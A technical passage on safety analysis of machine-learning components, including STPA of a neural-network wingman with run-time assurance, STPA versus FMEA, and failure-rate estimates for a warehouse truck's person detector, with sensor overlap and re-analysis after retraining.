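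Qi and colleagues compare their method, DeepSTPA, with an STPA that other researchers had done on an emergency brake. They rate STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They assigned these ratings themselves and give no counts or hours to support them. They also concede that a diagram with more control actions naturally produces more unsafe control actions. The comparison therefore shows that a larger diagram covers more, but not whether the additional findings would prevent an accident.

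The control loops around the truck's development are worth drawing even without the layers. The release manager is a controller, test reports are her feedback, and "approve the new threshold" is a control action. Approval is unsafe if the team has tested the threshold only on the original network and the truck runs the compressed one. Analysts who ask what feedback she receives will find that the test report leaves out which version the team tested, which an extra line in the report would fix.

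### A neural-network pilot with run-time assurance

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical US Air Force flight test named Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. The wingman has three safeguards. A run-time assurance program corrects commands that would bring it too close to the lead or out of the permitted airspace. An envelope protection monitor hands control to an onboard safety pilot if, for example, the speed or angle of attack leaves its permitted range. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

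Run-time assurance works here as a filter. It chooses the command u closest to the network's command u_des that still satisfies every safety limit:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i.

The state of the aircraft is x, and each BCᵢ is a barrier constraint, which restricts how quickly the aircraft may use up its remaining safety margin. A simple version for the truck shows the principle. Let d be the distance to a standing person and h = d − 3 m the margin. At speed v, the margin shrinks by v every second. If the designers allow the truck to use up the margin at a rate of no more than h per second, the constraint is

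−v + (d − 3 m) × 1/s ≥ 0, so v ≤ (d − 3 m) × 1/s.

At a distance d of 5 m from a person, the truck may drive at 2 m/s, at 4 m only at 1 m/s, and at 3 m it must stop. (This ignores the delay before the brakes take hold.) If a learned planner commands 2 m/s at 4 m, the filter reduces this to 1 m/s. If it commands 0.5 m/s, the filter changes nothing. The designers do not need to understand the planner, but they need a reliable value for d. If the camera network supplies that value and misses the person, the filter will not slow the truck for them.

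The analysis of Have Leash starts with five kinds of loss, from injured people to a failed test. The six hazards include flying too close to another aircraft, losing control, and a manoeuvre so violent that it harms the pilot. The diagram has 17 signals inside the wingman, and Hobbs and colleagues examined them for unsafe control actions. Some of the results are:

| Unsafe control action | Scenario | Requirement |
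|---|---|---|
| The network commands a dangerous manoeuvre | Its training did not consider the safety limits | Penalise violations in training or train with the filter switched on |
| The network's command comes too early or too late | The network and the aircraft are out of step | Synchronise them, for instance with one clock |
| The filter passes on an unsafe command | A position report is wrong | Check whether inputs are plausible and alert the pilot |
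| The filter gives no safe command | Somebody switched it on when the aircraft was already too close | Check the distance and warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The filter's command comes too late | The calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time available |
| The safety pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | End the test after a distraction or too long without sight |

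Hobbs and colleagues derived five requirements for the signal from the network to the filter and 16 for the signal from the filter onwards. The conventional part received more attention than the neural network, which makes sense because the flight's safety depends on the filter when the network is wrong. The most instructive scenario is a wrong position report, which both the network and the filter receive, so the same sensor error can make both wrong. A wrong but believable position passes the plausibility check. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view from the window, which would not be possible in a wingman without a pilot.

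The filter can also cause a hazard while working correctly. It has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, and might steer the wingman into it. Hobbs and colleagues also leave this hazard to the safety pilot. During the analysis, they found that their diagram lacked some signals, such as a message to the pilot when the filter's commands stop arriving.

Some requirements are weak. One requires a distracted pilot to end the test, but that pilot is the person least likely to notice the distraction. Others are unfinished because the designers have not decided how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or correct a harmless one. Hobbs and colleagues describe their tables as work in progress and report no flight or simulation tests of the requirements. The case shows that STPA can produce specific requirements for a system with a neural network, but not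 that these requirements are sufficient.

### Joining STPA to the Army's risk process

The US Army has to fit any analysis of the control loop into the eight elements of the MIL-STD-882E process, which run from documenting the approach to managing risk throughout the system's life. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a set of slides from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, shows the four steps of STPA alongside these elements. The slides present STPA as a supplement for hazards that arise without a failure, for instance from training, doctrine or the interaction of several systems. The office applied STPA to future Army aircraft and the drones they launch, which revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that involve several disciplines. Mutuel stresses the choice of the team, which needs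 a facilitator and representatives of operators and maintainers, and concludes that such analyses are "not a complete solution" for AI.

The manufacturer Bell combined STPA with MIL-STD-882E and the civil aviation guidelines in the Army's programme for a new reconnaissance helicopter. According to *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022), this made hazard identification more complete. The Army cancelled the programme in February 2024, so the aircraft will have no service record from which to judge whether this made it safer.

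STPA and the military standard fit together badly in risk assessment, the third element, because the standard's ordinary risk matrix needs a probability, which STPA does not produce. Mutuel's slides do not resolve this. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an Army-funded master's thesis at MIT, replaces probability with the effectiveness of the countermeasures. It distinguishes reduction through design, detection followed by a response, and training or procedures. Analysts combine this effectiveness rating with severity in a new matrix, either for each loss scenario or for each hazard. In slides on the same work, Yoo and Gregorian (2021) argue that the usual matrix relies too much on probability and reliability theory.

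The thesis demonstrates the matrix on a future military helicopter and does not deal with AI, but the idea suits AI components because nobody has to invent a failure rate for a network. For example, the supervisor might release the truck in front of a worker. The rating is poor if the only countermeasure is training the supervisor, but it improves if the designers limit every released truck to a speed at which the bumper can stop it. The analysts can justify both ratings without knowing how often the supervisor makes this mistake.

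However, a rating based on effectiveness does not account for how often a scenario arises. A daily scenario and one that arises once in 20 years get the same rating if their countermeasures are of the same kind and the harm is equally severe. The rating also has to apply to the particular scenario. The truck's scanner seems effective because it detects a person and triggers a response, but its beam passes over somebody lying flat. The matrix can therefore help a team decide which scenarios need better countermeasures, but, like the standard's software index, it cannot establish that the remaining risk is tolerable.

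### STPA and FMEA compared

There is little evidence on whether STPA finds more hazards than FMEA in machine-learning systems. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of such systems. The researchers explained both methods and asked for first impressions. Participants liked the structure of both. They thought FMEA neglects the interaction between people and the system, while STPA includes it but would require more training and more cooperation between teams. Several wondered how either method would work for a model without a defined use. Nobody applied the methods in this study, so it does not show which one finds more hazards.

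A later study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, did apply them, to a system that turns text into images. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each of three parts of the system's life. The first author led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each, while three co-authors commented on drafts. The results were almost equal in number:

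| Part analysed | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

STPA and FMEA both found that filters might remove too much or too little, and that a filter for foreign languages might delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethical requirements deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, and the product team receives no feedback from the filter that checks finished images. Rismani and colleagues judged the FMEA more thorough on the individual steps of a process.

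The late requirements also weaken the claim that STPA needs an extension to cover development, because Rismani and colleagues found them with the original method by drawing the teams as controllers. The gap in the surveyed papers therefore comes more from what analysts chose to draw than from STPA itself.

The equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and the researchers left out some process steps and control actions and call several of the lists non-exhaustive. The lead analyst also used the same interviews and workshops for both methods, and what she learned about the system in the first analysis could have helped her in the second. Because she led both, we cannot separate the effect of the method from that of her skill and interests. Someone with a background in human factors might notice late requirements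 in an FMEA too. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and most of the harms were social, such as offensive images, so the results may not apply to injuries.

There was also no list of the system's real hazards, so it was impossible to count what each method missed. A better test would give perhaps 20 teams the same description of a warehouse truck with a dozen known design flaws, randomly assign half the teams to each method, and allow every team the same number of hours. The researchers could then compare how many flaws the teams found with each method, and how much results varied between teams using the same method. Until somebody runs such a test, the short time reported for each analysis, 10 to 12 hours, is a good reason to do both on a function that could kill someone.

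## Estimating how often an AI error becomes a hazardous event

After an FMEA and an STPA, the truck's analysts have a long list of ways it could hit somebody. To decide whether the truck is safe enough to use, the warehouse operator also needs an estimate of how often the truck is likely to hit somebody. The same estimate shows whether the 1% limit in the data requirement, so far only an assumption, is strict enough.

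### The rate formula

For a single hazard, the estimate is a product of three factors:

rate of hazardous events = rate of dangerous situations × probability that the component errs throughout one × probability that no other safeguard acts.

For the truck, the dangerous situation is an encounter, in which it drives towards a person in its path. The network fails in an encounter if it misses the person in every frame in which braking would still help. The last factor is the share of these failures in which nothing else stops the truck. This is a conditional probability, so it depends on how often the scanner fails when the network has already missed someone, not on the scanner's overall failure rate.

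Accuracy on a test set does not measure any of these three factors. It usually counts images rather than encounters, it leaves out how often the truck meets people, and the test set's mix of scenes rarely matches the warehouse. For example, a network that misses people in a random 10% of frames is less accurate than the truck's network, which has a data gap that makes it miss 1 person in 1,000 throughout an encounter. But in the open aisle, the less accurate network has a probability of 0.1⁵⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰ of missing a person in all 50 frames, compared with 10⁻³ for the truck's network.

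Assume that the truck has 0.2 encounters an hour, or one every five hours. With the data gap and no other safeguard, the rate is

0.2 per hour × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

A warehouse with 20 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year would have 16 hazardous events a year. Not all of them would injure somebody, because a hazardous event can end without a collision. But the people this network misses are crouching or lying down and can't easily move out of the way.

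Assume also that the limit is 10⁻⁶ hazardous events an hour, or one every 12.5 years across the 20 trucks. The truck's rate is 200 times this limit. In practice, somebody has to justify such a limit. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles for doing so, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the truck, the obvious comparison is the accident record of forklifts with human drivers. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) add in a US government white paper, *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, that engineers have to check such requirements for the whole system as well as for each hazard. If the limit covers every way the truck could hit a person, only part of it can be allotted to missed detections.

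Rates from different situations add up. Suppose one encounter in ten happens at the rack, where the network has only five frames. The network with random misses then fails in these encounters at a rate of 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is acceptable. But if the truck waits for three detections in a row, it brakes too late in 12.5% of them, and the rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour.

### Adding the scanner

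Suppose the laser scanner fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters, for reasons that have nothing to do with the network, such as a breakdown. For the network with the data gap, the rate falls to

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

a fifth of the limit. However, the scanner's high beam passes over anyone lying flat. If 5% of the people whom the network misses are lying flat, the rate is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

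ten times the limit. The scanner's own test results would hardly reveal this. If the network misses half of the people lying flat, only 1 encounter in 10,000 involves such a person, so the scanner's overall failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. The rate of hazardous events rises by a factor of 50.

Retraining may not help either. Suppose the developers improve the network until it detects everybody who crouches or kneels, but it still misses the same people lying flat. It now misses 1 person in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The scanner misses every one of them, so the rate is

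0.2 × 1/20,000 × 1 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

exactly as before. Analysts therefore have to estimate the overlap between the two safeguards again whenever the network changes.

### How many encounters a test needs

The calculation behind the 299 staged approaches works for any failure rate p. For 95% confidence, the number n of independent trials without a failure has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

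For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, and ln 0.05 is roughly −3. The rule is therefore

n ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 300 trials, one more than the exact calculation for the staged approaches.

At 0.2 encounters an hour, the truck meets its limit if it fails in no more than 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters. How good the network has to be depends on the scanner:

| Arrangement | Hazardous events per hour with the data gap | Highest miss rate allowed for the network | Encounters without a miss |
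|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |
| Scanner that fails independently in 1 of 1,000 encounters | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Scanner that misses 5% of the people the network misses | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

In normal operation, 600,000 encounters take 3 million hours, or more than 340 years for one truck running continuously. Staging them at two minutes each would still take 20,000 hours. Staging the 30,000 encounters would take 1,000 hours and the 600 only 20, so developers have a strong incentive to assume that the scanner is independent. If they do, the network with the data gap has about a 55% chance of passing (0.999⁶⁰⁰). If it passes, the truck would go into service with ten times the permitted rate.

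The rule also requires that the network not miss anybody. If it misses one person, the developers need about 4.7/p encounters with no further miss. If they retrain the network because of that miss, they have a new network and must start the count again. The encounters must also resemble those in the warehouse, since 30,000 approaches to people standing upright are no evidence of how well the network detects people in other postures.

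To show that the scanner covers the network's misses, the developers have to test it on people the network misses. At the original miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the scanner may miss at most 10⁻⁶ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.5% of them. Showing this takes 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 approaches, all to people in postures and places where the network fails. In 600 encounters with randomly chosen workers, the network would miss fewer than one person on average, so the test would contain almost no relevant cases.

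The developers can now check their data requirement, under which the network may miss up to 1% of people who crouch, kneel or lie down. These are 1 in 500 of the people it meets, so the rate for the camera alone is

0.2 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

four times the limit. With the high scanner beam it could stay that high, if everybody whom the network still misses is lying flat. A second beam close to the floor could make the scanner's failures independent again, and the rate would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 1% limit is thus strict enough with the second beam but not without it. The other 499 of every 500 people need a test of their own.

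### How often sensors fail together

The 5% overlap is an assumption, and measurements of such overlaps are rare. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide some for cars. They ran two neural networks over the same scenes from the public dataset nuScenes. One used only camera images and the other only LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. For each of 187,544 objects, they recorded which network detected it. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, shows how often both would miss an object if they failed independently:

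| Objects | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All objects at 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All objects beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

In every row, the camera and LiDAR networks miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. The LiDAR network misses 64% of the pedestrians that the camera network misses, but 33% of those it detects. Adding LiDAR is still valuable, because the two networks together detect 63% of pedestrians, while the camera network alone detects 42%.

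The high miss rates do not mean that a car with these sensors would hit every third pedestrian. The data include distant and partly hidden people, and Cao and colleagues scored each frame separately, so a person both networks miss at 50 m may be detected at 20 m. They also counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one enough. A box 60 cm wide that is 33 cm off to the side therefore counts as a miss, although it might well be good enough to trigger the brakes.

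The joint failures are only 1.2 to 1.8 times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently, compared with the truck's factor of 50. This factor cannot be large when each sensor fails often. The LiDAR network misses 50.8% of pedestrians, so the share missed by both sensors cannot exceed 50.8%, which is 1.7 times the rate expected if failures were independent. For a scanner that misses 1 person in 1,000, the factor can be as high as 1,000. Developers therefore can't apply a factor from these road data to the truck.

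Strong light is a common cause because it overexposes camera images and saturates LiDAR sensors at the same time. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that, in tests of driving software that combines both sensors, strong light significantly increased safety violations. The software coped well with a tilted or shifted camera, but a tilted or shifted LiDAR was among the faults most likely to cause a violation. When a single program merges the data from both sensors, a fault in one can therefore be enough to cause a violation, and multiplying the two failure probabilities is wrong. The truck's scanner should stop the truck directly, without passing its signal through the network.

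Two models can also have the same weakness even if they use different sensors or share no code. Yu and colleagues warn that several models in a group can all fail because of poor training. If the truck's developers trained a second network on the same 100,000 images, it would have the same gap, and the last factor in the rate formula could be close to 1.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

The truck's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over people in ordinary and unusual postures, weighted by how often the truck meets them. Dong and colleagues turned this idea into a reliability model for classifiers. They divide everything the model could receive as input into small cells and calculate

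λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in use comes from cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall probability of a misclassification. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They make the cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct answer. To find the size, they measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
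2. They estimate how often each cell occurs in use by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. They feed random inputs from each cell to the model and count the wrong answers.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products and calculate a confidence bound.

Their simplest example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. The smallest distance between points of different classes was 0.004013 of the square's side, so they chose a cell width of 0.004 and got 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error probabilities was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often points fall in it raised the average to 0.49%, because most errors happened near the middle of the square, where points are most common.

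The same model's test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. The two figures should be close, because the method assumes that the data have the same distribution as the inputs in use, which makes the test error an estimate of the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Another possible explanation is that the procedure misses some errors. Many cells contain no data, so the correct answer there is unknown, and the procedure treats the model's majority answer as correct. As a result, a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as free of errors.

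The reported 97.5% confidence bound, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The bound covers only sampling uncertainty, and it seems too low even for that, since the reported variance would give a bound of about 0.88%.

Images have far too many cells to test them all. For these, Dong and colleagues compress the collected images into a few numbers to estimate how common each kind is, and test only a sample of small neighbourhoods around collected images. They compared networks after normal training and after adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images slightly to provoke errors:

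| Task and training | Test error | Estimated probability of a misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10), normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10), adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the colour photos, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated probability by more than two thirds. The estimate assumes that random changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel value are a normal part of use. If the camera rarely produces such noise, the normally trained network may be the better choice, so analysts need to examine real camera images before relying on either number.

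The whole model rests on seven assumptions:

- The existing data are sufficient to estimate the smallest distance between classes.
- The data represent actual use.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
- All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
- The estimates of frequency and error are independent of each other.
- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of neighbourhoods.

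Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are hard to justify. For the truck, the assumption about random guessing is the most dangerous. Suppose a cell contains images of a person lying on the floor, but nobody has collected any. If the network classifies every such image as an empty aisle, the procedure accepts that answer as correct and estimates the cell's error probability as zero. The version for images would omit the cell entirely, because it covers only the neighbourhoods around collected images. Dong and colleagues suggest having people label the doubtful cells, which works if somebody suspects where they are. The model can refine the estimate for known situations, but analysts still need a HAZOP or a similar method to find the others.

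### From a HAZOP to a required probability

Their main case study also starts with such a HAZOP, here of a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables and then docks by itself. The analysts applied guide words to the data flows between the robot's components. Applying "wrong value" to the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance, they identified a misclassified object as the cause, and erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection as consequences.

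A HAZOP row can contain several causes and consequences, so engineers cannot copy it straight into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues first write out a chain of events from each cause to each consequence. Each chain becomes a path in a fault tree, and gates join the paths. In the tree for losing the safe distance to a pipeline or cable, a misclassification is one of the events at the bottom. Engineers set a tolerable probability for the event at the top and work down the tree to find how often the network may misclassify. They then compare this limit with the estimate from the cell model. If the network misclassifies too often, the developers retrain it or change another part of the robot.

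The robot's network detects six kinds of object. On test images, its mean average precision (a common score for detectors, where 1 is best) was 0.917 after normal training and 0.854 after adversarial training. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.911 to 0.715. Dong and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training made this network more reliable by their measure. They are more cautious about a second case, a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Its score fell from 0.988 to 0.801 overall, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign. They say this loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

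The case study does not establish whether the underwater robot is safe enough, because it has no target for the event at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues would like to base one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they suspect that nobody has collected enough data, and they urge the industry to start.

Dong and colleagues count one image per object, the frame in which it first appears, because successive frames are not independent. This is statistically sound, but missing a worker only in the first of 50 frames does no harm. The truck's developers should count whole approaches instead of single frames. This would also cover late detections, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work, along with wrong positions and lost tracks.

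### Can a systematic error have a probability?

Some safety engineers reject this kind of calculation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the underlying design problems. She considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI for the same reason. The aviation software standard DO-178 takes a similar view of failure rates for conventional software.

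Yu and colleagues doubt that this view applies to AI. They argue that a learned model does have a failure probability, because its performance is statistical. They concede that the probability may be hard to calculate, because many hazards arise from inputs that nobody considered in training.

Specifying what the probability refers to resolves much of this dispute. A network with fixed parameters gives practically the same output for the same image, so its errors are systematic. But the people the truck meets and their postures vary, so the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is a property of the network in one warehouse. The errors of conventional software also depend on its surroundings, but developers can test a network on thousands of comparable encounters.

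Khlaaf is right that a rate does not help to find causes. For example, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour does not show that the network has trouble with people on the floor. Her objection to fault trees is weaker, because it applies to trees that contain only random failures of parts. The truck's tree also contained insufficiencies, and it revealed the high scanner beam without any numbers. It makes sense to look for causes first and estimate the remaining rate afterwards. The qualitative ratings leave out the estimate so that it does not become a reason to do less analysis.

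Very small probability estimates are especially suspect. No test could have confirmed the figure of 10⁻⁵⁰, which follows entirely from the assumption that frames are independent. If dirt on the lens hides the worker throughout one encounter in a million, the true probability is about 10⁻⁶.

### A risk index for defined operating conditions

Khlaaf's own proposal, written mainly for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, still uses frequencies. Analysts first define the operating conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which a harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards in combinations of these conditions. They give each hazard a hazard risk index, which combines a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 with a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable).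 In one example, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin gets 2B, which means that the harm is critical and probable. The analysts then add countermeasures and determine the index again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

Tying the index to operating conditions is the best part of the proposal. Khlaaf compares it with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The truck would need one index for a warehouse where people mostly stand and another for a warehouse where they kneel all day to reach low shelves.

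The weak part of Khlaaf's index is the frequency, which is the hardest number to obtain. Her paper leaves how to determine it out of scope. The index builds on MIL-STD-882E but reintroduces frequencies, which that standard avoids when it rates software.

The letters are also ambiguous without a time period. One of her examples defines "occasional" as a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, but does not specify whether this is per hour, per use or over a whole service life. With the camera alone, the truck has a 0.02% chance of a hazardous event in one hour, which is below this range, and about a 2% chance in 100 hours, which is within it. Analysts who use the index should write the period and the assumed conditions next to the letter, for instance "per 100 hours, with 0.2 encounters an hour and 1 in 500 people crouching or lying down". The warehouse operator can check both assumptions by having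 somebody count for a few weeks.

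## After deployment: changes, field data and accidents

The truck's estimated rate of hazardous events applies only to one version of the network, on one design of truck, in one warehouse. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives three conditions for trusting a system in the field: it must stay within its intended scope, keep working as well as before, and still carry acceptable risks. All three can change without any update to the hazard record.

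### How an analysis expires

Suppose the warehouse operator installs low shelves, and people now kneel to reach them. The share of people who crouch, kneel or lie down rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. The network still misses half of them, so it now misses 1 person in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the rate for the camera alone rises tenfold to 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. The truck itself has not changed, and whoever ordered the shelves probably doesn't know the hazard record exists.

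A change to another component can do similar damage. Suppose a technician raises the top speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s to move more pallets. The controller and brakes still take 1 s to respond, and the truck still decelerates at 2 m/s², so it now needs

2.5 m + (2.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) ≈ 4.1 m

to stop. It would hit a worker who steps out from behind a rack 4 m ahead even if the network detected her instantly.

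The Institution of Engineering and Technology compares this problem to a routine job whose risk depends on the state of the site that day. Crews hold a short briefing before they start such a job, and the institution suggests a similar "dynamic risk assessment" for AI components. For the truck, the analysts could list the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the speed, the height of the scanner beam and the share of kneeling workers, and put one person in charge of each. This would give the person who orders shelves a reason to call the analysts.

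### Re-analysis after retraining

Suppose the staff have switched from orange vests to grey jackets, and the truck often brakes for crumpled grey packaging on the floor. The developers add 8,000 images of people in grey jackets and 3,000 images of packaging, labelled as containing no people, and retrain the network. IEC 61508 calls for an impact analysis before such a change. The analysis starts with a list of everything that differs from the old version, including the images, labelling rule, training settings and decision threshold.

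The analysts then go back to the data FMEA. None of the 8,000 new images of people shows anyone lying down, while the 3,000 images of packaging show low grey shapes on the floor. A worker lying down in a grey jacket would look similar, so the network may have learned to ignore her. The analysts can suspect this before anyone runs a test.

Next they have to reopen every row of the hazard record that depends on the network's output, because all detections share the same parameters. The severity ratings can stay, because the truck's speed, load and tasks have not changed.

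| Row | What the retraining could change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | The network takes people on the floor for packaging | Repeat the staged approaches, posture by posture |
| False alarm | The truck brakes less for packaging but more for grey jackets on hooks | Count unnecessary stops on normal routes |
| Late detection | The network detects people at a shorter distance | Measure the distance at the first detection |
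| Supervisor releases the truck in front of a person | Fewer stops are false, but she still expects packaging | Review her decisions after the update |
| Broken scanner | Nothing | None |

Suppose the two versions perform as follows in 100,000 encounters:

| Posture | Encounters | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 99,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Crouching or kneeling | 190 | 95 | 30 |
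| Lying flat | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 40 |

The new version misses 60% fewer people. But the scanner stops the truck for people who crouch or kneel, and its high beam passes over those lying flat. With the new version, the rate of hazardous events is about

0.2 per hour × 10/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

twice the old rate. A test on 10,000 random encounters would include about one person lying flat, so it would hardly reveal the problem. Twenty staged approaches to people lying flat would be enough, because the old version would miss about ten of them and the new version all twenty.

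The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends automated tests that check each new version against the original pass criteria. These tests only help if the criteria are good. In this example, the new version passes the old mark of 99.9% for all people together by a wider margin than the old version did, even though it misses five people whom the old version detected. Those five misses matter more than the 65 that retraining fixes, so the developers should also compare the versions case by case and examine every person whom only the old version detected.

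### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices normally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. Changes that stay within the plan need no new application.

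A plan for the truck might allow retraining on new images of clothing and packaging, with a separate pass mark for each posture. It would exclude a higher speed or a different camera, which need a new analysis. The retraining for grey jackets would be a permitted change, but the new version would fail its test. The plan's main advantage is that the developers set the pass marks before they have a version they want to release. But if they had written the plan before anyone thought of posture, the same version would have passed.

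### What field data reveal about an assumed rate

The warehouse's 20 trucks run 80,000 hours a year, so at 0.2 encounters an hour they meet people about 16,000 times. With the original network and the high scanner beam, the earlier assumptions predict what the operator should find in a year:

| Field data | Expected in a year | What the data can hide |
|---|---|---|
| People who crouch, kneel or lie down in a truck's path, counted on sampled video | 32 | Seasonal peaks, if the sample is short |
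| The scanner stops a truck for a person the network missed | About 15 | People whom both devices miss |
| A truck comes within 3 m of a person without braking | 0.8 | Near misses that nobody reports |
| The supervisor stops a moving truck | No prediction | Whether the truck or her attention has changed |

Disagreements between the sensors are the most informative, because they are frequent enough to count. The operator should find about four in three months. If there are twelve, the assumed miss rate is almost certainly too low, since chance would produce that many less than one time in 1,000. Somebody has to check the images from each disagreement, though, because the scanner also stops for packaging.

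A year without near misses is much weaker evidence. The warehouse has about a 45% chance of such a year at the expected rate of 0.8 near misses a year, and would have a 92% chance if the trucks met their limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so a clean year is little help in telling which rate is true. Near misses are still worth collecting because they are the only one of these sources that can reveal a person whom both the network and the scanner missed.

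Operator interventions are the hardest to interpret. If the supervisor stops fewer trucks than last year, the trucks may have improved, or she may have stopped watching. For each intervention, the developers should replay the recorded data to find out whether the truck would have braked on its own.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires carmakers to plan for collecting field data, evaluating the risk found in the field, taking countermeasures, and periodically re-evaluating the argument that the AI system is safe. Manufacturers also need a way to respond when they find an unacceptable risk, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that manufacturers must approve any modified AI system again before it returns to service. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers may have to adjust the safety requirements as well as the model during operation.

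Much of this has to start before the system is finished. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an example written for the British standards body, lists the safety requirements that support measures during operation among the early duties. The example is a network that detects stop signs. The safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, from which the engineers derive a requirement that the network detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames. A fleet can check the number per 1,000 miles more directly, because it counts whole signs rather than frames. For the truck, an equivalent early requirement would be to store the last 5 seconds of images whenever the scanner stops the truck and the network reports nobody. The operator would need those images to count how many of the stops involved a person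 the network had missed.

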